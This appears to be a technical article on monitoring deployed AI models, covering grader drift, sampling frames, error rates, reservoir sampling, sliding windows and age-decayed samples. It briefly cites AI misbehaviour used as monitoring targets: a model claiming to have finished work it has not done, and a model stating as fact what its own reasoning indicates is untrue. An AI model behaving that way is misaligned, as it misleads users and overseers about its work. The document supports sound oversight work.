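# Sampling and drift detection for monitoring the behaviour of deployed AI models

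## What is logged, what is scored and what counts as a change

Monitoring a deployed AI model means recording what the running system does and checking those records for signs that its behaviour has changed. Operators of ordinary software watch response times, error rates and uptime. Those measures still matter for a chatbot or a coding assistant, but they miss failures in which the service stays available and returns technically valid responses that have become less relevant, fair or safe, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026).

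The operator can find that kind of failure only by grading the responses, but a large service produces far more of them than anyone can grade. So the operator grades a sample and compares the results with earlier ones. The statistical methods are decades old, but there is little evidence on how well they work for live AI services. Naveed and colleagues found a monitoring approach or tool in 78 academic and industry sources. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report a test in live production.

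A hypothetical chat service has 100,000 users, who each send ten messages a day. If a turn is one user message and the model's response, the service handles 1,000,000 turns a day, of which the operator can grade 2,000. On a normal day, 1% of turns show a behaviour the operator wants to keep rare, such as the model claiming to have finished work it has not done. Then the rate rises to 1.5%. The operator wants to know that the rate has risen, how soon the rise can be detected, and what caused it.

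### What a production log holds

Each turn leaves a record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard from an open-source software logging project, lists the fields that a record of a model call should have. They include the time of the call, an identifier for the conversation, the model that the caller requested, the model that answered, and the address of the server.

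The two model fields can differ. In the standard's examples, the request names "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". An operator who stores only the requested name may therefore see the same label after the version changes. The server address is the closest the format comes to recording the route, meaning the hardware, software and configuration that served the request. The fields for a model call include no user or account identifier, so an operator has to add one to know which turns came from the same person.

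Logging the message text is optional, as is logging the system prompt, the instructions the operator gives the model before the conversation. OpenTelemetry marks both as likely or possible sources of sensitive information. Without the system prompt, the log can miss an edit that changes the model's behaviour, because every other field can stay the same. Without the messages, there is nothing to grade. Some operators accept that. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a service with hundreds of millions of users that, because of strict compliance rules, is monitored entirely through structured stand-ins for the data.

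### From a response to a score

A grader decides whether a turn shows the behaviour of interest. It can be a person, a small classifier or a language model with written instructions. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes the interaction at time *t* as a triple of prompt, response and any feedback that follows. Grading is then a function that turns this triple, together with the history before it, into a number. In the simplest case, the number is 1 if the grader flags the turn and 0 if it does not, and the average of these numbers is the flagged rate.

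The measured rate depends on whether the unit is a turn or a conversation. If a forty-turn conversation contains one bad response, a rate per turn counts one flagged turn out of forty, while a rate per conversation counts the whole conversation as flagged. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled user turns uniformly, and their graders labelled only the final response in each conversation excerpt. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The most common for the model GPT-5.4 was presenting as fact something that the model's own reasoning indicates is untrue, which appeared in about 322 of every 100,000 turns, or roughly 0.3%. The invented service's 1% is therefore high, and most real targets are rarer and harder to measure.

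### Three things that can move the rate

The same message can draw different responses on different occasions, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, accordingly treat a single response as one draw of a random variable. It follows that an input does not simply lead to a flag or not. It has a chance of leading to one. Write *P*(*x*) for the share of traffic that consists of input *x*, *Q*(*y* | *x*) for the chance that the system answers *x* with response *y*, and *G*(*x*, *y*) for the chance that the grader flags that response. Then

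*c*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*y* | *x*) · *G*(*x*, *y*), summed over all responses *y*,

is the chance that input *x* ends in a flag, and the flagged rate is the average of that chance over the traffic:

*R* = Σ *P*(*x*) · *c*(*x*), summed over all inputs *x*.

*R* depends on only three quantities, and a change in any of them can change it. Suppose that 10% of the invented service's turns ask for a long task, and that 5.5% of those turns end in a flag, compared with 0.5% of all other turns. The overall rate is 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%. Three different events could each raise it to 1.5%.

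| What happened | Share of long tasks | Flagged, long tasks | Flagged, other turns | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal day | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Users bring more long tasks | 20% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| The system handles long tasks worse | 10% | 10.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| A stricter grader flags 1 in 200 of the turns it used to pass | 10% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

An increase in long tasks is traffic drift, a change in who uses the model and what they ask. Worse handling of those tasks is a behaviour change, a change in how the deployed system responds to the same input. The system includes more than the model's weights, so a new system prompt, search index or server configuration can also change *Q*. Rolling back the model would help with a behaviour change, but it would do little about traffic drift and nothing about the grader.

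Machine learning has older names for parts of this. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Covariate shift is the special case in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces this notion to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Traffic drift is covariate shift if the flag is treated as the label.

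Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and label. Behaviour change counts as concept drift, though the fit is loose. In the textbook case, the model stays the same while the world changes, as when spammers find new phrasings that get past an old filter. With a deployed language model, the operator or supplier often changes the system itself. Xie makes this point and lists the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy as places where drift can start. A new grader also changes the relation between input and flag, so a concept drift detector will react to it just as it reacts to a new model.

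Traffic and behaviour are also harder to separate in a conversation than in the formula, because the input to each turn after the first includes the model's earlier responses. If a new version asks more clarifying questions, users will reply differently, and the change in behaviour becomes traffic drift one turn later. The definition still works for a single turn, as long as "the same input" means the whole conversation up to and including the latest user message.

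Operators overlook the grader more easily than the other two. When the grader is a language model, they usually reach it through an API that another company may control, and the supplier can replace the model without notice. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that a falling quality score may therefore mean a worse product or only a changed grader. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), changing the grader from Mistral-Small 3.1 to version 3.2, with the same prompts and score threshold, replaced 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that an upgrade within one model family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Neither of these two studies concerns safety flags, so effects on those may differ in size.

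Li's remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the current grader re-scores at regular intervals. Neither the users nor the deployed model can affect those items, so a lasting shift in their scores points to the grader. In all 60 test runs, the method correctly attributed a silent version change to the grader. It misses grader changes that affect only kinds of response absent from the anchor set. A small set can still be useful. *LLM Judges as Raters* caught four of five shifts with 20 essays. Operators can also re-grade old material that already has scores. Williams and colleagues used recomputed figures for GPT-5 on one set of test prompts because the graders had changed since OpenAI first published results.

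### The sampling frame

A sample can represent only the turns that had a chance of entering it. Statisticians call these turns the sampling frame, and for AI services it is often much smaller than the total traffic.

OpenAI's study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 excluded many kinds of traffic. For their main analyses, Williams and colleagues used only traffic from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. They left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies' software calls the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also dropped every conversation with a file attachment because their processing pipeline could not handle attachments. They state that their rates are most representative of this filtered traffic. OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT use, which run to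 September 2026, have a different frame and cover only Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts.

A bigger sample would not fix this, because it would still come from inside the frame. Suppose that 40% of the invented service's turns lay outside the frame and that the operator measured a rate of 1% inside it. The rate for the whole service would be 0.8% if the unseen turns had a rate of 0.5%, and 1.8% if they had a rate of 3%. The graded turns are consistent with both. There is reason to expect the unseen turns to have a different rate, since people who attach files or run coding agents ask for different things than people who chat.

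The frame can also change. If the pipeline starts to accept attachments, or a new privacy setting leads many users to withdraw their data, the mix of turns in the sample changes overnight even though users behave as before. In the formula this looks like traffic drift. An operator who keeps a dated list of exclusions can at least tell that the frame has changed. For the arithmetic below, the invented service's frame contains all 1,000,000 turns.

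### What one day's sample can reveal

At a true rate of 1%, a random sample of 2,000 turns contains 20 flagged turns on average, but the count might be 16 one day and 25 another by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a rate *p* and *n* graded turns, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.01 × 0.99/2,000) = 0.0022, or about 0.22 percentage points. Roughly 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so on a normal day the measured rate will usually be between about 0.56% and 1.44%.

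The size of the log barely affects the standard error. A service with ten million turns a day would have the same standard error of 0.22 points if it graded 2,000 of them. Halving that error takes four times as much grading, or 8,000 turns a day.

A hypothesis test turns this into a rule for raising an alert. It starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed and identifies which results would then be rare. Suppose the operator knows that the normal rate is exactly 1% and raises an alert whenever the day's sample contains 28 or more flagged turns. If nothing has changed, this rule produces a false alarm on about 5% of days, or about nineteen times a year with daily checks. If the rate has risen to 1.5%, the sample contains 30 flagged turns on average and the rule produces an alert on about 67% of days. This probability of catching a real change of a given size is called the power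 of the test.

Nineteen false alarms a year may be enough to make a team stop reading the alerts. Raising the threshold to 34 flagged turns cuts false alarms to about one a year, but power falls to about 25%. The detection delay (the time between a real change and its alert) also grows, with the first alert coming on average on the fourth day after the rise instead of the first or second. With the sample size fixed, a threshold that gives fewer false alarms always gives a longer delay.

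All these figures depend on the assumption that the graded turns are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that knowing one turn's result doesn't help predict the next and that every turn has the same chance of a flag. Some methods need only a weaker property called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally probable, but they aren't independent, because an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. If graded turns from last week and this week are exchangeable, swapping their dates also leaves the joint distribution unchanged, and a test can make use of this.

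The operator's random draw is enough to justify the formula for estimating what share of today's log the grader would flag. Williams and colleagues use the same formula for their error bars. It is harder to tell whether the system has changed since last week, because the logs themselves vary. Turns from one user tend to resemble each other, and Xie considers exchangeability difficult to justify for deployed language models because users adapt to earlier responses, retrieval sources change, tools create feedback loops and updates shift the responses. In OpenAI's data, the median category varied more within a single deployment than between one deployment and the next, although Williams and colleagues caution that changes to the system prompt along the way confound the comparison. A normal rate of exactly 1% every day is therefore an idealisation, and a real service's daily figure will usually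 vary by more than 0.22 points.

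## Reservoir sampling from a log of unknown length

The error calculations above assume that the operator can draw 2,000 turns at random from a day's log. This is easy once the day is over and the whole log is on disk, because the operator can number the turns and pick 2,000 of the numbers at random. It is harder while turns are still arriving, because the operator doesn't yet know how many there will be. The operator could keep each turn with a fixed probability of 0.2%, which yields about 2,000 turns on a day with a million. But on a day with 1.3 million, this yields about 2,600, and the graders only have time for 2,000.

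Reservoir sampling draws exactly *k* turns from a log of any length. The program reads the log once and holds *k* turns in a store called the reservoir. Every set of *k* turns must have the same chance of being the final sample, whatever the number of turns *n* in the log. *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (Vitter, 1985) gives the example of records on a magnetic tape of unknown length, where an extra pass to count them could take a long time. An operator with a live log may have a different reason to read it only once, such as a rule against storing messages that nobody will grade.

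### Algorithm R

The simplest method is Algorithm R, which Vitter credits to Alan Waterman. The first *k* turns fill the *k* slots of the reservoir. For each later turn *t*, the program draws a whole number from 1 to *t*, each equally likely. If the number is *k* or less, the new turn replaces the one in the slot with that number; otherwise, the program discards the new turn. Turn *t* therefore enters with probability *k*/*t*, and the turn it replaces is equally likely to be any of the *k* in the reservoir.

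Here is one possible run with two slots and five turns, A to E.

| Turn | Number drawn | Result | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | none | A fills slot 1 | A | empty |
| B | none | B fills slot 2 | A | B |
| C | 2 (from 1 to 3) | C replaces B | A | C |
| D | 3 (from 1 to 4) | no change | A | C |
| E | 1 (from 1 to 5) | E replaces A | E | C |

There are 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 equally likely sequences of draws, and each of the ten possible pairs results from exactly six of them. Later turns are less likely to enter but face fewer chances of eviction, and the two effects cancel. C enters with probability 2/3, survives the arrival of D with probability 3/4 and survives the arrival of E with probability 4/5, which multiplies to 2/5. E only has to enter, which also has probability 2/5.

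The same cancellation works for any *k* and *n*, and a proof by induction shows why. After the first *k* turns, the reservoir holds all of them, so each has an inclusion probability (the chance that the method selects it) of *k*/*k* = 1. Now suppose that after *t* turns each one is in the reservoir with probability *k*/*t*. Turn *t* + 1 enters with probability *k*/(*t* + 1). A turn already in the reservoir loses its slot with probability *k*/(*t* + 1) × 1/*k* = 1/(*t* + 1), so it survives with probability *t*/(*t* + 1). The chance that an older turn is still there is therefore

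*k*/*t* × *t*/(*t* + 1) = *k*/(*t* + 1),

the same as for the new turn. If the claim holds after *t* turns, it also holds after *t* + 1, and so it holds up to *n*.

In a simple random sample, all sets of *k* turns are equally likely, which is a stronger condition than each turn having the same chance of selection. An operator who picks a random starting point and then takes every 500th turn gives each turn the same chance, but can never select two neighbouring turns together. A second induction shows that Algorithm R meets the stronger condition. Suppose that after *t* turns each set of *k* turns has probability 1/C(*t*, *k*) of being the sample, where C(*t*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* turns out of *t*. We then need to show that each set of *k* turns from the first *t* + 1 has probability 1/C(*t* + 1, *k*).

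If the set leaves out the newest turn, the reservoir must already have held exactly that set, and the newest turn must have failed to enter. The second event has probability (*t* + 1 − *k*)/(*t* + 1). If the set includes the newest turn, the reservoir must have held the other *k* − 1 members plus one further turn, for which there are *t* + 1 − *k* candidates, and the newest turn must have replaced that one, with probability 1/(*t* + 1). Either way the set has probability

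1/C(*t*, *k*) × (*t* + 1 − *k*)/(*t* + 1) = 1/C(*t* + 1, *k*),

so all sets stay equally likely.

### Skipping turns with Algorithm L

Algorithm R draws a random number for nearly every turn, although few turns enter. The first *k* always do, and after that turn *t* enters with probability *k*/*t*. Adding these up gives an expected number of entries of about

*k*(1 + ln(*n*/*k*)).

For 2,000 slots and a million turns, the expected number of turns that enter the reservoir is 2,000 × (1 + ln 500), or about 14,400. Vitter shows that no one-pass method can admit fewer on average, because the log might end at any moment and turn *t* must therefore have at least a *k*/*t* chance of entering. Grading should wait until the day is over, since an operator who grades each turn as it enters will grade about 14,400 turns, of which about 12,400 are later replaced.

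A faster program works out how many turns to skip before the next entry. Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders (2019), in *Communication-Efficient (Weighted) Reservoir Sampling from Fully Distributed Data Streams*, call this the key insight of the optimal algorithms by Vitter and by Kim-Hung Li, who published his in 1994. Li's version, Algorithm L, is the shorter of the two. To see how it works, imagine that every turn carries a key, a random number between 0 and 1, and that the reservoir always holds the *k* turns with the smallest keys. Let *W* be the largest key in the reservoir. A new turn enters only if its key is below *W*, which happens with probability *W*. The number of turns that fail before the next success then follows a geometric distribution, just like the number of failed rolls before a die shows a six, and the program can draw it in one step:

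skip = ln *U* / ln(1 − *W*), rounded down,

where *U* is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The program passes over that many turns and puts the next one into a randomly chosen slot. (The turn that leaves is the one with the largest key, which is equally likely to be in any slot.) The reservoir now holds *k* keys spread evenly at random between 0 and the old *W*. The largest of *k* such keys has the same distribution as *W* × *U*^(1/*k*), so the program multiplies *W* by a fresh *U*^(1/*k*) and starts again. It never needs the individual keys, only *W*, which begins as *U*^(1/*k*) when the reservoir first fills.

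Halfway through the invented service's day, *W* is about 2,000/500,000 = 0.004 and the average skip is about 249 turns. Each replacement uses three random numbers, one each for the skip, the slot and the new *W*. The whole day takes about 37,000 random numbers, while Algorithm R needs 998,000.

This mattered a great deal in 1985. Vitter's timings on a VAX 11/780 computer imply about 160 seconds for Algorithm R on a log of this size and about nine seconds for his own skipping method, Algorithm Z. Today the difference rarely matters. Startin, in *reservoir sampling*, found that the popular library Dropwizard Metrics still uses Algorithm R, and concluded that the faster methods only really matter when measuring very fast operations. Since a chatbot's response takes far longer than a random draw, and both methods produce the same kind of sample, an operator can choose whichever is easiest to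 check.

### Random keys and many servers

A program can also generate the keys that are only imaginary in Algorithm L. It gives every turn a random key and keeps the *k* turns with the smallest keys. Because the keys are independent and come from the same distribution, every set of *k* turns is equally likely to have the smallest keys. The program has to store a key with each turn in the reservoir, but the stored keys let it combine samples from different machines.

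A large service needs this because many servers write its log. Suppose one server handles the 100,000 long-task turns from the earlier example, of which 5.5% are flagged, and another handles the remaining 900,000 turns, of which 0.5% are flagged. Each keeps a reservoir of 2,000. If the operator pools the two reservoirs and draws 2,000 turns at random, on average half will be long-task turns, although these make up a tenth of the traffic. The measured rate will be about 3% when the true rate is 1%.

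The error also depends on how the service divides its work, which is a problem for monitoring. If the operator adds a second server for long tasks and pools three reservoirs, the measured rate rises to about 3.8%, even though neither the users nor the model has changed.

Random keys avoid this. The operator pools the 4,000 turns with their keys and keeps the 2,000 with the smallest keys. Any turn whose key is among the 2,000 smallest in the whole log is also among the 2,000 smallest on its own server, so neither server has discarded a turn that belongs in the final sample. This gives the sample a single machine would have drawn from the full log, with about 1,800 turns from the busy server and 200 from the quiet one.

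Machines can also share a threshold while the log is still growing. In Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders's method, each machine keeps only turns with keys below the current threshold. After each batch, the machines jointly find the *k*-th smallest key, make it the new threshold and discard everything above it. They tested the weighted version on up to 256 machines with 5,120 processors and reported good speedups.

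If the servers ran Algorithm R and stored no keys, the operator can still merge their samples correctly, provided each server counted its turns. In *Simple, Optimal Algorithms for Random Sampling Without Replacement*, Ting (2021) does this by drawing a random value for each server to stand in for the key of its first excluded turn. For a server with *n* turns and a sample of *k*, this value follows a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*) distribution, with a mean close to *k*/*n*. In the example, the values would be around 0.0022 for the busy server and 0.02 for the quiet one. Both samples include every turn whose key would fall below the smaller value, so the merged sample keeps all 2,000 turns from the busy server and keeps each turn from the quiet one with probability 0.0022/0.02, or about 222 turns. The operator can then randomly reduce the total to 2,000.

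A server can also compute a turn's key by hashing the turn's identifier instead of drawing the key at random. The hash looks random but is always the same for a given identifier. *Multi-Objective Weighted Sampling* (2015) points out that the program can therefore regenerate the key when needed instead of storing it. If the logging system delivers a turn twice, both copies get the same key, which makes the duplicate easy to spot.

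### Weights and separate groups

Sometimes the operator wants certain turns to have a higher chance of selection, for example because long tasks go wrong more often. The standard one-pass method comes from Efraimidis and Spirakis (2006), in *Weighted random sampling with a reservoir*. Each turn has a weight *w*, and the program draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1, computes the key

*u*^(1/*w*)

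and keeps the *k* turns with the largest keys. A higher weight pushes the key towards 1. With *u* = 0.5, a turn of weight 1 gets the key 0.5 and a turn of weight 5 gets 0.87. For any two turns, the chance that the first has the larger key is *w*₁/(*w*₁ + *w*₂), or 5/6 for weights of 5 and 1.

An equivalent version uses −ln(*u*)/*w* and keeps the smallest keys, which Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders recommend as numerically more stable. It works as if every turn had an alarm clock set to a random time, with heavier turns tending to ring earlier and the first *k* to ring forming the sample. Each turn's key depends only on its own weight and random number, so weighted samples from several servers can be merged just as uniform ones can. Posit (2020) describes a version of this method in sparklyr, a tool for using R with tables that Spark divides among many machines.

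A turn's inclusion probability is not exactly proportional to its weight. The method behaves as if it picked turns one at a time, each with probability proportional to its weight among those that remain. Efraimidis (2010), in *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams*, gives an example with four items of weight 1, 1, 1 and 2 and a sample of two. Inclusion proportional to weight would give probabilities of 0.4 for each light item and 0.8 for the heavy one, but the key method gives 0.433 and 0.7. A simulation in notstatschat's *Another way to not sample without replacement* (2024) drew three of seven items 100,000 times, and an item of weight 3 appeared only about 2.3 times as often as one of weight 1.

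Both examples select a large part of the population, and the gap nearly disappears when the sample is a small part of a long log. If the invented service gives long tasks a weight of 5 and all other turns a weight of 1, a long task is about 4.99 times as likely as another turn to enter the sample of 2,000. Efraimidis describes an older reservoir method by M. T. Chao that makes the probability of inclusion exactly proportional to weight. The exception is any item so heavy that its proportional probability would exceed 1, which the method always includes.

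With these weights, the sample contains about 713 long tasks instead of 200. Its raw flagged rate is about 2.3%, so the operator has to correct for the weights before reporting a rate for the whole service.

Keeping a separate reservoir for each group is a simpler way to make sure that a small group appears in the sample. Suppose a new model version serves 1,000 of the day's million turns. A uniform sample of 2,000 would contain two of them on average, and none on about one day in seven. A 100-slot reservoir reserved for that version would always yield 100. The program needs only a count of the turns in each group, and it can open a new reservoir when a new version name appears in the log. To get the overall rate, the operator multiplies each group's rate by its share of the traffic and adds the results. With separate reservoirs for the two servers above, the operator would have got the correct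 1% this way.

The grading budget limits the number of groups. Twenty groups with 100 slots each use up all 2,000 grades. If 1% of turns are flagged, a group's sample of 100 contains one flagged turn on average, and the estimated rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. That is precise enough to detect a new version that fails constantly, but not a rise from 1% to 1.5%. The log must also record each turn's group on arrival, so turns can be grouped by version or language but not by anything that only the grader can determine.

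### Hashing users to follow the same people

The methods so far select individual turns, but the program can select users by hashing the user's identifier instead of the turn's. The invented service could grade every turn from users whose hash, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is below 0.002. That is about 200 of its 100,000 users and, at ten turns each, 2,000 turns a day. Any server can apply the rule without communicating with the others, and the rule picks the same users every day. It also applies to new users, so the sample changes as the customer base does.

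The number of selected users changes with the size of the service. An operator who wants a fixed number can keep the *k* users with the smallest hashes. The operator can also merge such lists from different data sets. *Stream Sampling for Frequency Cap Statistics* (2015) describes the method for keys in general, which is to pool the lists, keep the *k* smallest values and add up each key's totals across the data sets.

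Following the same users lets the operator compare each user's turns before and after a new version, so a difference between two groups of users can't be mistaken for a change in the model. It also keeps whole conversations together, which helps a grader who needs the context. But the error from the choice of users doesn't average out over time. If the 200 users happen to have a flagged rate of 1.3%, the sample will show about 1.3% every day. This constant error does little harm when detecting a change in the rate, but it makes the estimate of the rate itself wrong. The sample also covers fewer people. A uniform sample of 2,000 turns includes about 1,980 users, and 2,000 turns from only 200 users provide less information if each user's turns resemble one another.

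The sample can also be biased if the operator uses the same hash for something else. Companies often release a new version gradually, starting with users whose hash falls below some limit. If that limit is 0.01 and monitoring selects hashes below 0.002, every graded user has the new version while 99% of all users still have the old one. Operators usually prevent this by adding a fixed piece of text, called a salt, to the identifier before hashing, using a different salt for each purpose. Changing the monitoring salt occasionally also selects new users, so the same people's messages are not graded indefinitely.

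### A reservoir that never restarts

The daily sample of 2,000 turns comes from a reservoir that the operator empties at midnight. If the operator never emptied it, then after 100 days of a million turns each, every turn would have the same chance of being in it, 2,000 in 100 million. Each day, including the most recent, would therefore contribute 20 turns on average. The number of turns entering the reservoir each day would fall as the log grew, from about 14,400 on the first day to 1,400 on the second and 20 on the hundredth.

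This makes the reservoir usable as a reference sample, the set of older turns that defines normal behaviour. It covers weekdays and weekends in proportion, and no single odd day has much influence. By the hundredth day, only about 20 new turns a day need grading.

The reservoir is a poor current sample, meaning the recent turns that the operator compares with the reference. Its 20 turns from the last day contain an average of 0.2 flagged turns at a rate of 1%, and 0.3 at a rate of 1.5%. If the rate rises to 1.5% on day 101 and stays there for 30 days, the rate in the reservoir rises only to about 1.12%, an increase of roughly half a standard error. Comparing the reservoir with a copy from the day before does not help, because about 1,980 of the 2,000 turns are the same. The reservoir also slowly takes in turns with the changed behaviour while it serves as the reference, which is a reason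 to freeze a copy of it before a major update.

Emptying the reservoir at midnight removes turns from earlier days, but the period the sample covers then grows from one hour at 1 a.m. to nearly 24 hours just before midnight. To always cover the latest 24 hours, the program has to remove each turn once it is 24 hours old, which neither Algorithm R nor Algorithm L does.

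## Sliding windows and samples that favour recent traffic

A sliding window is the most recent stretch of a log, and it moves forward as new turns arrive. An operator can set its length by count or by time. When traffic is heavy, a window of the last 1,000,000 turns covers fewer hours, and a window of the last 24 hours holds more turns.

The operator also chooses how far the window moves between checks. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) uses a window of size *W* that advances by a slide of size *S*. If *S* equals *W*, the windows do not overlap, as with a sample that restarts every midnight. A seven-day window that advances once a day shares six days with the previous window.

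The invented service can sample a seven-day window by keeping the last seven daily samples of 2,000 graded turns, 14,000 in all, and discarding the oldest sample each midnight. *Data-Stream Sampling* (Haas, 2016) describes this design as stratified sampling from a sliding window. If traffic varies from day to day, the operator has to weight each day's rate by that day's total number of turns.

### Fixed and moving references

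To detect a change, the operator compares the current window with a reference sample. A fixed reference is the same set of older turns at every check, such as the four weeks before a model launch. A moving reference follows the current window, so each week is compared with the week before. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce data, uses a moving reference on one dataset and a fixed one on another, and notes that the fixed one needs much less computation.

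A moving reference can miss a slow change. Suppose the flagged rate rises steadily from 1% to 1.5% over 100 days. Each week's rate is then only 0.035 percentage points above the previous week's, while the difference between two weekly rates has a standard error of about 0.12 points, so the weekly comparison will almost certainly look normal throughout. Comparing the last week with the original 1% would show a rise of more than three standard errors.

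Even a sudden change stays visible for only a limited time. If the rate jumps to 1.5% and stays there, the current week fills with changed turns over seven days, and the reference week fills with them over the next seven. After 14 days the difference is back to zero, although the rate is still 1.5%.

A fixed reference has neither weakness, but it becomes outdated. If the share of long tasks doubles over a year, traffic drift alone raises the flagged rate to 1.5%, as in the earlier example. The comparison then produces alerts every day, which make a real behaviour change hard to notice. The operator can replace the reference periodically, but any change that has already happened then becomes part of the new baseline.

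The same current sample can be compared with last week's sample and with an older reference, so making both comparisons adds little grading. If this week's sample matches last week's but differs from a reference six months old, the change was probably gradual, or it happened more than two weeks ago.

### Removing expired turns

Daily samples are enough when the window moves once a day. An operator who wants a sample that always covers the last 24 hours has to remove each turn as it expires, and a plain reservoir has no correct way to replace it. Leaving the gaps open shrinks the sample, while filling each gap with the next turn to arrive makes the sample uneven whenever traffic changes.

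Suppose the service handled 60,000 turns between 9 and 10 a.m. yesterday and only 30,000 in the same hour today. The sample holds about 120 of yesterday's 60,000. As they expire, 120 of today's 30,000 replace them. Each turn from that hour today therefore has a 0.4% chance of being in the sample, twice the chance of the other turns.

In a window with a fixed count, one turn expires for each turn that arrives, and replacing each expired turn in the sample with the new arrival gives a simple random sample at every moment. But Haas points out that successive samples are highly correlated. Each replacement comes exactly 1,000,000 turns after the turn it replaces, so at about the same time of day. If the first sample contains too many afternoon turns, later ones will too. *Succinct Sampling on Streams* (Braverman, Ostrovsky and Zaniolo, 2018) adds that the method is vulnerable to malicious behaviour,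 because anyone who learns which turns the program selected can work out which ones it will select next.

*Sampling from a moving window over streaming data* (Babcock, Datar and Motwani, 2002) introduced two methods that avoid this fixed pattern. One of them, chain sampling, works for windows that hold a fixed number of turns, *n*. Each chain supplies one sampled turn, so a sample of 2,000 needs 2,000 independent chains.

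Once the first window is full, each new turn becomes a chain's sampled turn with probability 1/*n*. Whenever the program stores turn *i*, it also picks a random position from *i* + 1 to *i* + *n* for that turn's replacement. Those are the turns that will be in the window when turn *i* expires, so each is equally likely to replace it. When the chosen turn arrives, the program stores it and picks its replacement in the same way. If a new turn becomes the sampled turn before the old one expires, the program discards the old chain and starts another.

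Haas shows that a chain needs room for about *e* (2.7) turns on average, so the 2,000 chains hold about 5,400 turns instead of the full million. Because the chains are independent, two of them sometimes select the same turn. There are about two such duplicates at any time, and a few extra chains make up for them.

Priority sampling works for windows set by time, where the number of turns varies. The program gives each arriving turn a random priority between 0 and 1 and samples the turn with the highest priority in the window. It can delete a turn once a later one arrives with a higher priority, because the later turn will also expire later and the earlier one can no longer be selected. Suppose turns A, B, C and D arrive with priorities 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. The program deletes B when C arrives and keeps A, C and D. When A expires, C becomes the sampled turn.

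The *j*-th most recent turn is still in memory only if it has the highest priority among the latest *j*, which has probability 1/*j*. The expected number of stored turns is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*,

or about 14.4 for a window of a million. A sample of 2,000 from 2,000 independent runs takes about 28,800 stored turns.

A single set of priorities takes less memory and produces no duplicates. The sample is the *k* turns with the highest priorities, and the program deletes a turn once *k* later turns have higher ones. The *j*-th most recent turn is still stored with probability *k*/*j*, or 1 if *j* is at most *k*. Adding these probabilities gives about 14,400 stored turns, the same number that enter an ordinary reservoir in a day. *Parallel Streaming Random Sampling* (2019) accordingly treats the method as reservoir sampling in reverse. The priorities also work like the random keys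 described earlier, so the operator can merge samples from several servers.

These figures are averages, and Braverman and colleagues object that in a long enough log, memory use will eventually go far above them. Their method for count windows divides the log into blocks as long as the window and draws a reservoir of *k* turns from each. At 300,000 turns into a new block, about 600 of the 2,000 turns in the previous block's reservoir have expired. The program replaces them with turns drawn at random from the new block's reservoir. It never holds more than 4,000 turns, and samples from windows that do not overlap are independent.

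Many operators do not need the memory savings. A million turns of a few kilobytes each take up a few gigabytes, so an operator who is free to store the messages can keep the whole window and draw a new sample whenever they need one. The methods above are more useful to operators who must limit how many messages they keep.

Turns can also leave the log out of order, for example when users ask the operator to delete their data. In *Non-Uniformity Issues and Workarounds in Bounded-Size Sampling*, Gemulla, Haas and Lehner found that several published methods for handling deletions produce uneven samples. They recommend random pairing, which matches each new turn with a randomly chosen earlier deletion. The new turn enters the sample only if the deleted one was in it. After 10,000 deletions, 20 of them from the sample, the next turn enters with probability 20/10,000. Once 10,000 new turns have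 arrived, the sample has regained exactly 20 turns. The program needs only two extra counters, one for deletions from the sample and one for all others.

### Samples that fade with age

A window gives a turn full weight until it expires and none afterwards. The alternative is to make older turns gradually less likely to be in the sample. In Aggarwal (2006), *On Biased Reservoir Sampling in the Presence of Stream Evolution*, the chance that turn *r* is still in the sample when turn *t* arrives is proportional to

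*e*^(−λ(*t* − *r*)),

where λ sets the speed of the decay. The half-life, the number of turns after which this chance has halved, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ.

The program is simpler than Algorithm R. Once the reservoir is full, every new turn replaces a randomly chosen turn in it. A turn in a reservoir of *k* slots survives each arrival with probability 1 − 1/*k*, so it survives *a* arrivals with probability (1 − 1/*k*)^*a*, which is close to *e*^(−*a*/*k*). The decay rate λ is therefore 1/*k*. With 2,000 slots, the half-life is 1,386 turns, or about two minutes at a million turns a day.

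For a longer half-life, the program admits each new turn only with probability *k*λ. A half-life of seven days is 7,000,000 turns, so

λ = 0.693/7,000,000 ≈ 0.000000099,

and the entry probability is 2,000 times that, or about 0.0002. About 198 turns enter per day. Half of the reservoir then comes from the last seven days, a quarter from the seven days before, and so on. The daily grading takes a tenth of the usual budget.

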